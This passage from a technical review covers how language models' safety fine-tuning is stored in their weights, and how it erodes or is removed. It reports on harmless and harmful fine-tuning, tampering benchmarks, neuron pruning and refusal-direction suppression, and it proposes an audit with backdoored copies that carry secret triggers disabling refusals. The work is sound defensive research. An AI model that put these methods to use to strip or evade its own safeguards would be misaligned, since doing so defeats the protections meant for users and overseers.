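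Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings between their activations. Changing a "quote type" signal in the sparse model changed the dense model's choice of quotation mark. They suggest training such a sparse counterpart for refusal or deception alone, but have not reported doing so. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in dense pretrained models without training a sparse one.

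### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of three tasks. Drori then used the same search to find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

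In another test, the full model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had different genders. On sentences where they had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. A circuit that simply chose the opposite of the second person's gender would fail this way.

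A reviewer could make the same mistake with refusals by finding a circuit that explains every prompt used in the search but fails on others. Drori's results are evidence against the search method, not against sparse training itself. They also come from a variant that sets unused components to zero. Drori suspects that freezing those components at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful but larger circuits.

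Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual MLP weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and have a language model write a short program that predicts where the weight matters. The program passes if it applies to at most half of all tokens, restoring the weight only at those tokens recovers at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring it only at the other tokens recovers at most 25 percent. One weight, for example, mattered at the Python words "import" and "from".

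The next table gives the share of nonzero weights whose programs passed reliably on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. Weight sparsity made individual weights about six times as likely to have a simple description, but more than 90 percent of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lacked one.

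The method would struggle with refusal because its programs test for particular tokens or their close neighbours and can't express an idea such as "the user wants to hurt someone". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that the programs describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Because the method needs text to measure a weight's effect, it could miss a weight that responds only to a rare trigger.

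### An audit of refusal

None of these methods has yet located refusal or any other safety behaviour in a language model's weights. The sparse models that Gao and colleagues studied were trained only on Python code and had not learned to refuse. The gated models examined by Gerstner and Schütze and by Avrahamy and colleagues included some that were safety-tuned, but the weights of gated models are the hardest to interpret.

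Bilinear models offer the most practical way to close this gap, because they lose little performance and a reviewer can compute exactly how fine-tuning changes each layer. If $Q$ describes how a layer writes along a refusal direction before safety fine-tuning and $Q'$ describes it afterwards, $Q' - Q$ captures the whole change along that direction. If small changes in thousands of neurons served the same purpose, they would add up to a few large eigenvalues of $Q' - Q$, so a behaviour that looks distributed across neurons could still be readable. If the eigenvalues were all of similar size, the change would be spread across many eigenvectors as well as many neurons, and inspecting the weights would help much less.

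Researchers could test this with a converted model of about a billion parameters. One team would fine-tune several copies to refuse harmful requests, then weaken the refusals in some copies and add a secret trigger that disables refusals in others. A second team would receive the weights and the original base model, and try to identify the altered copies and the layers responsible. A third team would only be able to run prompts, and comparing its results with the second team's would show how much access to the weights helps. Repeating the test with a SwiGLU version fine-tuned on the same data would show how much of any advantage comes from removing the gate's nonlinearity.

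## Measurements of the weight change and of how easily it is undone

Researchers can measure how safety fine-tuning changed a model's weights even when they can't tell what those weights compute. They subtract the old weights from the new ones to see how many changed, by how much and in which directions. They can then train the model further, or remove selected components, to see how much it takes to make the model stop refusing. If the measured weight changes predicted how easily the refusals could be undone, developers could compare architectures by measuring weights alone.

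### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared publicly released models before and after several kinds of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and preference training, including DPO, changed between 4 and 32 percent of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent. None of these comparisons isolated safety training, but preference training is a common way to teach refusals.

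The 5 percent of weights that changed were spread across the whole network, with a similar share in nearly every layer and matrix except the normalization layers, which hardly changed. An update spread this evenly can still reach every neuron. The changes also had at least 99 percent of the maximum possible rank on average, so unlike a LoRA adapter's changes, they were not confined to a few directions.

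These few weights were enough to learn the task. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model did at least as well on every test, and 94 percent of its weights matched the first model's. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

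### Rounding

Most of this sparsity seems to come from how computers store the weights. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of size $|w|$, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about $|w|/128$ apart, so rounding hides any change smaller than about $|w|/256$. The optimizer normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which small steps add up, but the model runs on the rounded copy.

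For example, a weight of 0.02 must move by more than 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. The rounded value would therefore change only after more than 20 steps in the same direction, and it may never change if the gradient keeps changing sign.

Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that most weights in current language models are large enough for rounding to erase a single Adam step. Consistent with this, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the rounded weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed at each step. By contrast, in a reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54 percent of the weights in the 32-bit copy stayed the same from one step to the next.

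Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the most direct test in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training entirely in 32-bit precision. The model performed equally well, and the sparsity disappeared.

The measured sparsity also depends on how changes are counted. With the fixed cut-off of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used, a weight of 0.0001 could move by 10 percent and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, and found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with between 0.6 and 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The two methods therefore do differ in the rounded weights, though for some models the sparsity is much lower than the earlier figures suggest. Raising the learning rate largely removed the sparsity.

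Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. Training tended to change the same weights in five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the versions were trained separately and differed in data and training method. In one layer's down matrix, 59 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 45 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model biases training towards changing certain weights.

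However, rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. Small weights need only small changes to reach a new rounded value, and all five versions started with the same small weights. The overlap disappeared when Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights without changing the model's function, but a rotation also changes which weights are small. Comparing weights of equal size would better separate the two explanations.

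These results don't suggest that the activation function has much effect on the sparsity. The overlap was almost identical for the gate, up and down matrices, and the chance levels imply that training had changed about 60 percent of the weights in each. In a ReLU model, inactive neurons could also leave some weights unchanged. Researchers would need the 32-bit weights to distinguish this effect from rounding, and developers rarely release them.

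### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

A change can involve most of the weights and still lie along only a few directions. If some of those directions affected only safety, a developer could protect them during later training. In 2024, Wei and colleagues reported that removing a small set of weights could break a model's refusals while largely preserving its other abilities, which raised hopes of finding a part of the model that served only safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, put that set at about 3 percent of the weights.

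In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a safety region in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between each base model and its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to split it into perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. They repeated the analysis with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. If the largest directions encoded safety, later harmful training should interact with them differently from harmless training.

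The researchers trained the aligned models further on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new change lay along the largest directions. The share was the same for both and no higher than for random directions. They then kept only the part of each change along the largest directions. Compared with an equally large random part, it improved mathematics more after mathematics training and did more harm after harmful training. Any change along these directions therefore seems to have a strong effect.

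Removing the alignment directions was no more selective. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then deleted the part of the weight change that lay along those directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced mathematical ability faster than deleting random directions did. Among the pairs of weight changes they compared, those from harmful training and safety training were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar.

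This is strong evidence against protecting safety by blocking changes along a few directions in each matrix, but it doesn't show that safety changes resemble other changes in every respect. The projections filter only one side of each weight matrix, so they can't isolate a change by the inputs that activate it. The safety change in the small GELU transformer trained on an artificial language was distinctive in this way, because it responded mainly to unsafe inputs.

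### Why harmless training can erode refusals

Developers often find that a model refuses less after they train it further on harmless text. This is surprising in a network with billions of weights. If safety depends on $d$ of the $n$ directions in weight space, a random weight change has only about $d/n$ of its squared length along them. For 1,000 such directions in an 8-billion-parameter model, that is one part in eight million.

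Springer and colleagues argue that training does not stay random. They describe how much safety a model loses after a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ by

$$\tfrac12\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta ,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe behaviour, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. They assume that a few directions have very large values in $F$ and that the gradient of the harmless task is at first almost perpendicular to them. A defence that checks only this first gradient would find nothing wrong. The curvature of the task's loss can then bend the path of training towards the sensitive directions.

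A toy example with two weights shows how this happens. Let $a$ be a weight that matters for the new task and $s$ one that matters for safety, both starting at zero. The new task has the loss

$$L(a,s) = -a - \gamma\, a s .$$

Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 + \gamma s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \gamma a .$$

At the start, only $a$ moves. But as $a$ grows, so does the push on $s$. Early in training, $a \approx t$ and therefore $s \approx \gamma t^2/2$. If safety has curvature $\lambda$ along $s$, the loss of safety is

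$$\tfrac12 \lambda s^2 \approx \tfrac18 \lambda \gamma^2 t^4 .$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Safety can thus look intact for a while and then fail quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove that safety loss in a full network grows at least this fast early in training if the new task's curvature couples its gradient to the sensitive directions. Their proof assumes idealized gradient descent and, in its simplest form, a starting model that behaves perfectly on safety. The growth rate alone doesn't predict how many training examples a model can tolerate, because that depends on $\gamma$, which could vary widely between tasks.

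Their theory does not mention the activation function, but the choice of function could affect the coupling. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on all the harmless data, the gradient and curvature for its weights are both zero, so neither causes training to change those weights until a change elsewhere in the network makes the neuron active. SiLU and GELU neurons are almost never protected in this way. If ReLU gates produce neurons that activate only on harmful requests, as the experiment on clustered data suggests they might, full fine-tuning on harmless data would not change those neurons' weights.

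### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the erosion in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions with no harmful content. Some copies had first received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
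|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

A perfect safety score before fine-tuning did not predict how safe a model would stay. When all weights were trainable, the copies trained on 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples than the released models did. LoRA preserved most refusals at first, but its advantage shrank with more data, especially in Llama.

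The training also damaged other abilities, though less severely. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after 100 examples. Guessing gives 25 percent, so Llama lost nearly a third of its score above chance. Qwen lost less than 5 points. Llama's refusals therefore collapsed partly because the training harmed the model in general.

Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced unsafe answers only somewhat. In the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, one such selection led to unsafe answers on 54 percent of requests, compared with 83 percent for random examples. This fits the geometric account, in which a harmless first gradient offers little protection.

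Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last MLP layers. They measured the largest value of the Fisher matrix for refusals in each part of the network. Safety training had lowered this value about 100-fold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the value rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down projection, compared with 1.2-fold for a science question-answering task. They infer that harmless training makes the model's route from recognizing harm to refusing fragile again.

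The rise could also be a result of the failure. This version of the matrix uses the gradients that would make a fixed refusal more likely, and those gradients grow when the model gives that refusal a lower probability. The value should therefore be larger in any model that has just stopped refusing, whatever the cause. This doesn't explain why the rise appeared mainly in the last layers, but it makes the size of the rise weak evidence of a cause.

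Their causal test has a similar problem. Copying the residual stream after the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing. But that vector contains the contributions of every layer, and only a normalization step and the output matrix follow it. Copying it would therefore restore nearly all of the preference even if the damage had occurred in layer 5.

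The quick return of refusals is better evidence that the model can still recognise harm. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Signals favouring refusal still rose through the damaged model's layers, but signals favouring compliance rose earlier and higher. Harmless training had apparently strengthened compliance more than it had erased refusal. If so, protecting silent ReLU neurons would preserve the refusal signal without ensuring that the model refuses.

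The number of changed weights doesn't seem to predict this kind of loss. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on new tasks and measured how much of their earlier abilities they forgot. The size and sparsity of the weight change were unreliable predictors of forgetting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task was a better predictor, accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in their language-model experiments. Reinforcement learning kept this divergence smaller than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting. The researchers tested general knowledge and skills, not refusals, so it remains to be shown whether reinforcement learning on harmless tasks also weakens safety less.

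### Tampering with 21 models

Deliberate tampering is a harder test. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning and changes to internal activations. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried many settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general test fell by no more than 10 percent. A separate evaluator scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing answers.

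For every model, at least one form of tampering raised the score above 0.74. The worst scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Five models had received published defences against tampering. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

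These results can't show whether the activation function matters. The models all come from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families, which use SwiGLU, so the benchmark has no plain MLP or ReLU-gated model for comparison. Adding a ReLU model from another family would not be enough, because the families also differ in pretraining and safety training. Even the effect of instruction and safety training changed direction between families. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version, whereas tuned Llama models usually scored higher than their base versions.

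Tuned and base Llama models refused about equally often after tampering, but the tuned ones gave better answers to harmful requests. A model can therefore appear more resistant to tampering merely because it is less capable, and an architecture that reduced a model's general quality could appear safer for the same reason.

Tampering this strong also limits how much models can differ. Hossain and colleagues found larger differences when they tuned the defences against a much weaker form of harmful fine-tuning. One defence lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama-3-8B. The amount of tampering needed to reach a given level of harm would be more informative for comparing architectures than the worst score after an extensive search.

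### Whether concentrated safety is easier to remove

Concentration matters most when someone removes parts of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tested this with *Addition by Subtraction*, a method from November 2026 that prunes a model's safety-critical neurons while retraining it to refuse without them, and then restores them. The next table gives harmfulness scores from 0 to 1 for the original and retrained models after three published kinds of interference. The first two remove neurons, and the third suppresses the refusal direction.

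| Model | First neuron test | Second neuron test | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The tests included a new search for neurons in the retrained models, so looking in the wrong places doesn't explain the improvement. The retrained models refused at most 4 percent of harmless test prompts. They also became more resistant to ordinary jailbreaks, which suggests that some of the improvement came from stronger refusals as well as from their wider spread across neurons.

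Gemma's gates use GELU and the others use SiLU, but the two Llama models differ from each other about as much as Gemma differs from either. The results therefore provide no evidence that the gate function matters.

Evidence from reasoning tasks also suggests that partial removal damages leaner weight changes more. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that discarding part of a supervised update did little harm, while discarding part of a reinforcement learning update clearly reduced performance.

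Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test their models against harmful fine-tuning, which they consider a separate threat. Chua, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) ran such a test on their defence, HARC, which links two directions in the residual stream, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing, so that activating one also activates the other. HARC lowered the average jailbreak score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.43 to 0.09 with little effect on harmless requests, but its protection disappeared after fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Circuit Breakers, an older defence that redirects the whole residual stream at two layers, kept some of its protection until about 400.

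Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's collapse to its narrow target, since the attacker has to disturb only a small region. Their own comparison casts doubt on this explanation, because ordinary supervised refusal training has no such target and failed after about as many examples as HARC did. HARC and Circuit Breakers also differ in their objectives, training data and number of training steps, and the comparison covers only one model. A third defence, RepBend, acted across all layers and appeared to survive only because it refused most requests, including more than 80 percent of harmless ones.

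A defence that resists retraining doesn't necessarily resist the removal of neurons. Circuit Breakers slowed retraining in one study, but when Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested it on Llama-3-8B, its protection depended on how the neurons to remove were chosen. It lowered the harmfulness score from 0.81 to 0.16 in the first neuron test, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 in the second.

The gradient formulas help explain why removal and retraining can have different results. Suppose 100 neurons each have an activation and a slope of 1 on a harmful request, and together give refusal a lead of 1 over compliance. This lead is $\sum_i a_i c_i$, where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $c_i$ is how far its value vector points towards refusal. In a concentrated network, one neuron has $c_i = 1$ and the rest have 0, while in a distributed one every neuron has $c_i = 0.01$.

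Removing the most important neuron reduces the lead to 0 in the concentrated network and to 0.99 in the distributed one. Retraining is different because it can change every active neuron, including those that had nothing to do with refusal. If the gradient pushes directly against refusal, one small step of plain gradient descent lowers the lead in proportion to

$$\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; \lVert z \rVert^2 \sum_i c_i^2 ,$$

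where $z$ is the layer's input. The first sum comes from the value vectors and is 100 in both networks. The second comes from the read weights and is 1 in the concentrated network but 0.01 in the distributed one. Concentration therefore speeds up retraining through the read weights only.

Even that difference disappears with a sign-like optimizer, because the squares become absolute values and $\sum_i |c_i|$ is 1 in both networks. Adam behaves this way on its first step and approximately so afterwards, so spreading refusal over more neurons may do little to slow someone who retrains the model with Adam. The calculation covers only one layer and one step, but it fits the finding that HARC and ordinary refusal training failed at about the same point.

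ReLU's exact zeros could help protect safety fine-tuning from accidental erosion, but they offer no comparable protection against deliberate retraining. A ReLU neuron that fires only on harmful requests keeps its weights during harmless fine-tuning, because the data never activate it. Harmful fine-tuning data do activate it, so it receives gradients like any other active neuron.

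## Training methods that assign behaviour to a chosen part of the network

In ordinary fine-tuning, the location of a change depends on the data, the optimizer and which neurons are active. A developer can instead choose the location in advance by controlling which weights each training example may update. Researchers have used this approach mainly to remove dangerous knowledge, and not yet to store refusals. Their experiments still show how firmly training can tie a behaviour to one part of a network, and how deleting that part affects the model.

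### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that blocks or rescales gradients differently for different training examples. If a neuron has activation $a$ and the developer assigns it a mask $m$ for some example, the training program replaces $a$ with

$$\tilde a = m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ passes the number forward but lets no gradient back. Whatever $m$ is, $\tilde a$ equals $a$, so the model's prediction stays the same. The gradient that flows back through the neuron, however, shrinks to $m$ times its usual size. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, a mask of 0 blocks the example, and a negative mask pushes the neuron away from what the example would teach it.

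To remove a topic from a language model, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. Expand: before training, add new neurons to some of the MLP layers.
2. Route: train on all the text, but mask the original neurons on tokens from the unwanted topic, so that the new neurons do most of the learning there.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model with GELU neurons, trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. The mask depended on the token, so "tree" was strongly routed and "the" hardly at all. Deleting the extra neurons had almost no effect in a control model trained without routing, so in the routed model, the routing had put the knowledge in those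 neurons.

When every unwanted story was labelled, data filtering, which trains a model from scratch without those stories, produced the model that was hardest to retrain on them. After allowing for general damage, gradient routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, a conventional unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted text. When some of the unwanted stories had no label, gradient routing outperformed both RMU and data filtering, although the model also became worse at ordinary stories.

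### Absorption

Filtering fails with incomplete labels because the model learns from every unwanted text that the filter misses. Under gradient routing, much of that learning still happens in the designated neurons, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that labelled examples first create useful neurons in the designated region, which then also respond to similar unlabelled text and help predict it. This leaves little error, so the other neurons get only a weak gradient towards learning the same thing.

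The explanation requires the designated neurons to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. An older design, DEMix, gives each topic its own MLP and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went through the general MLP, which learned from them, and DEMix showed no absorption.

Absorption can also extend to related examples that were not labelled. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

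Cloud and colleagues got a more mixed result with a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and 20 steps on two virology documents. The loss ended 0.18 above its original value on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than those words.

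### Selective gradient masking

In a plain MLP, the original method's mask on neuron $i$ multiplies the gradient of the neuron's read weights by $m$. It does not affect the gradient of the neuron's value vector, $a_i e$, because that gradient does not pass back through the neuron. Unwanted text can therefore still change the value vectors of masked neurons. Under ReLU, only the active neurons' value vectors would change, whereas under GELU or SiLU almost all of them would change a little.

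*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap by masking the gradients of the weights themselves. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few MLP neurons and one attention head in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and treats the training text in three ways.

| Training text | Parts used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | whole network | reserved part only |
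| Labelled safe | everything except the reserved part | everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | whole network | all |

The rest of the network learns from the safe text to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled, and then tried to remove the Spanish. With 20 percent unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking, yet after deletion it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This means less than 1 percent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled stories. Leakage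 fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, with the reserved part fixed at 64 neurons and one attention head per layer.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They took a model trained with perfect labels, switched off all masking and measured the gradients that new stories produced. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did. The two languages differed much less in the other weights, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

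A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The mislabelling arose naturally, because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology. The next table expresses each model's loss as the share of the ordinary model's training compute needed to reach that loss. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

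| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter biology | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept nearly twice as much knowledge of related sciences as the strict filter did. It reduced general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5 percent of training compute, while the filtered models improved there because they used the compute saved by filtering to train on other articles.

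Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had learned biology normally. The model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, but the strictly filtered model also took 350, and the weakly filtered one took 325. The seven-fold gap between masking and RMU therefore reflects how shallow RMU's unlearning is. Masking made biology about as hard to relearn as if the model had never read about it.

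Even before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. With looser masking and a larger reserved part, the figure was 70 percent before deletion and 12 percent after. A developer who wants both a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else has to compromise between them.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for that purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each restricted subject. The main experiment had four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main MLP.

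On a batch of virology text, the model uses its main MLPs and the virology modules. The update always changes the virology modules, but it changes the shared weights only with a set probability, 0.5 in this experiment. On a batch of general text, the model sometimes also switches on a random module, so that its general skills remain regardless of which modules are present later. After training, the developer can delete any combination of modules.

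Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 80 percent of its training. The next table shows the average ratios for a small model trained on children's stories, where the restricted subjects are four story topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text.

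| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performed as well as filtering, which needed a separate training run for each of the five versions. Neither method brought the model's ability to predict text on the removed topics close to zero, because much of predicting a story about aliens depends on knowing ordinary English.

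The match held for the four real subjects in an 800-million-parameter model. It also held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, tested with virology kept and the other three subjects removed. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and recovered less when retrained. These scores are relative, and Roland and colleagues note in a blog post about the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. The retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, and the researchers expect a better-equipped adversary to recover more, even from filtered models.

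Separate LoRA adapters, a simpler alternative, did as well as GRAM in most of these tests. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and taught it each restricted subject through its own adapter. This method needs no gradient masking, and it also performed similarly to the filtered models at every size. GRAM did better in two respects. With all four modules switched on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, while the adapters interfered with one another. When the researchers hid half of the labels, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. However, they hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss unusual or disguised documents. The blog post lists such errors as an open question.

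The more often training text updates the shared weights, the more it improves the shared network, and the more knowledge remains after the module is removed. In the small story model, raising the probability of these updates from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed ones.

Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or training on human feedback would strengthen or erode the separation, a limitation that matters especially for safety fine-tuning. Both kinds of training normally update the whole network after pretraining, so they could spread restricted knowledge outside its module. The researchers also warn that some dangerous knowledge overlaps too much with useful knowledge for any method to separate the two, and that their method would complicate the training of production models. Another limitation they list is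 that they measured prediction loss instead of performance on real tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

### Memory layers

Gradient routing needs labels that say which text belongs where. A memory layer limits the weights that an example can change without any labels, through its architecture. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a table of a million slots replaced one of the 22 MLP layers. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned. For each token, the layer compares a query with the keys, retrieves the set $I$ of best matches, and computes

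$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i V_i, \qquad \text{output} = W_2^\top\big(y \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(W_1^\top x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $V_i$ is the value in slot $i$, and the weights $s_i$ add up to 1. Four heads retrieve 32 slots each. A slot outside $I$ has no effect on the output, so its gradient is exactly zero, as with a silent ReLU neuron or an expert that the router skips. The difference is one of degree: at most 128 slots in a million take part for any one token.

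Over a batch, the number grows quickly, just as it does for ReLU neurons. With 64 sequences of 64 tokens, the layer performs 524,288 lookups. Some of the retrieved slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and Lin and colleagues found that training every retrieved slot still made the model forget a lot. They therefore trained only the slots with the highest values of

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}.$$

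Here $c(i)$ counts the lookups of slot $i$ in the current batch, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is the number of batches in $B$ that use slot $i$. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores $\log 1 = 0$, however often the current batch retrieves it. The logarithm is about 4.5 for a slot that only 10 of them use. Training the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezing the rest of the model was enough to teach it new facts.

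Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested its older knowledge on separate questions. The score fell by 89 percent after full fine-tuning, 71 percent after LoRA and 11 percent after sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods taught the new facts about equally well. LoRA also freezes the original weights, so freezing alone can't explain the difference. A LoRA adapter acts on every input, including questions about old facts, whereas a changed memory slot affects the output only when the model retrieves it.

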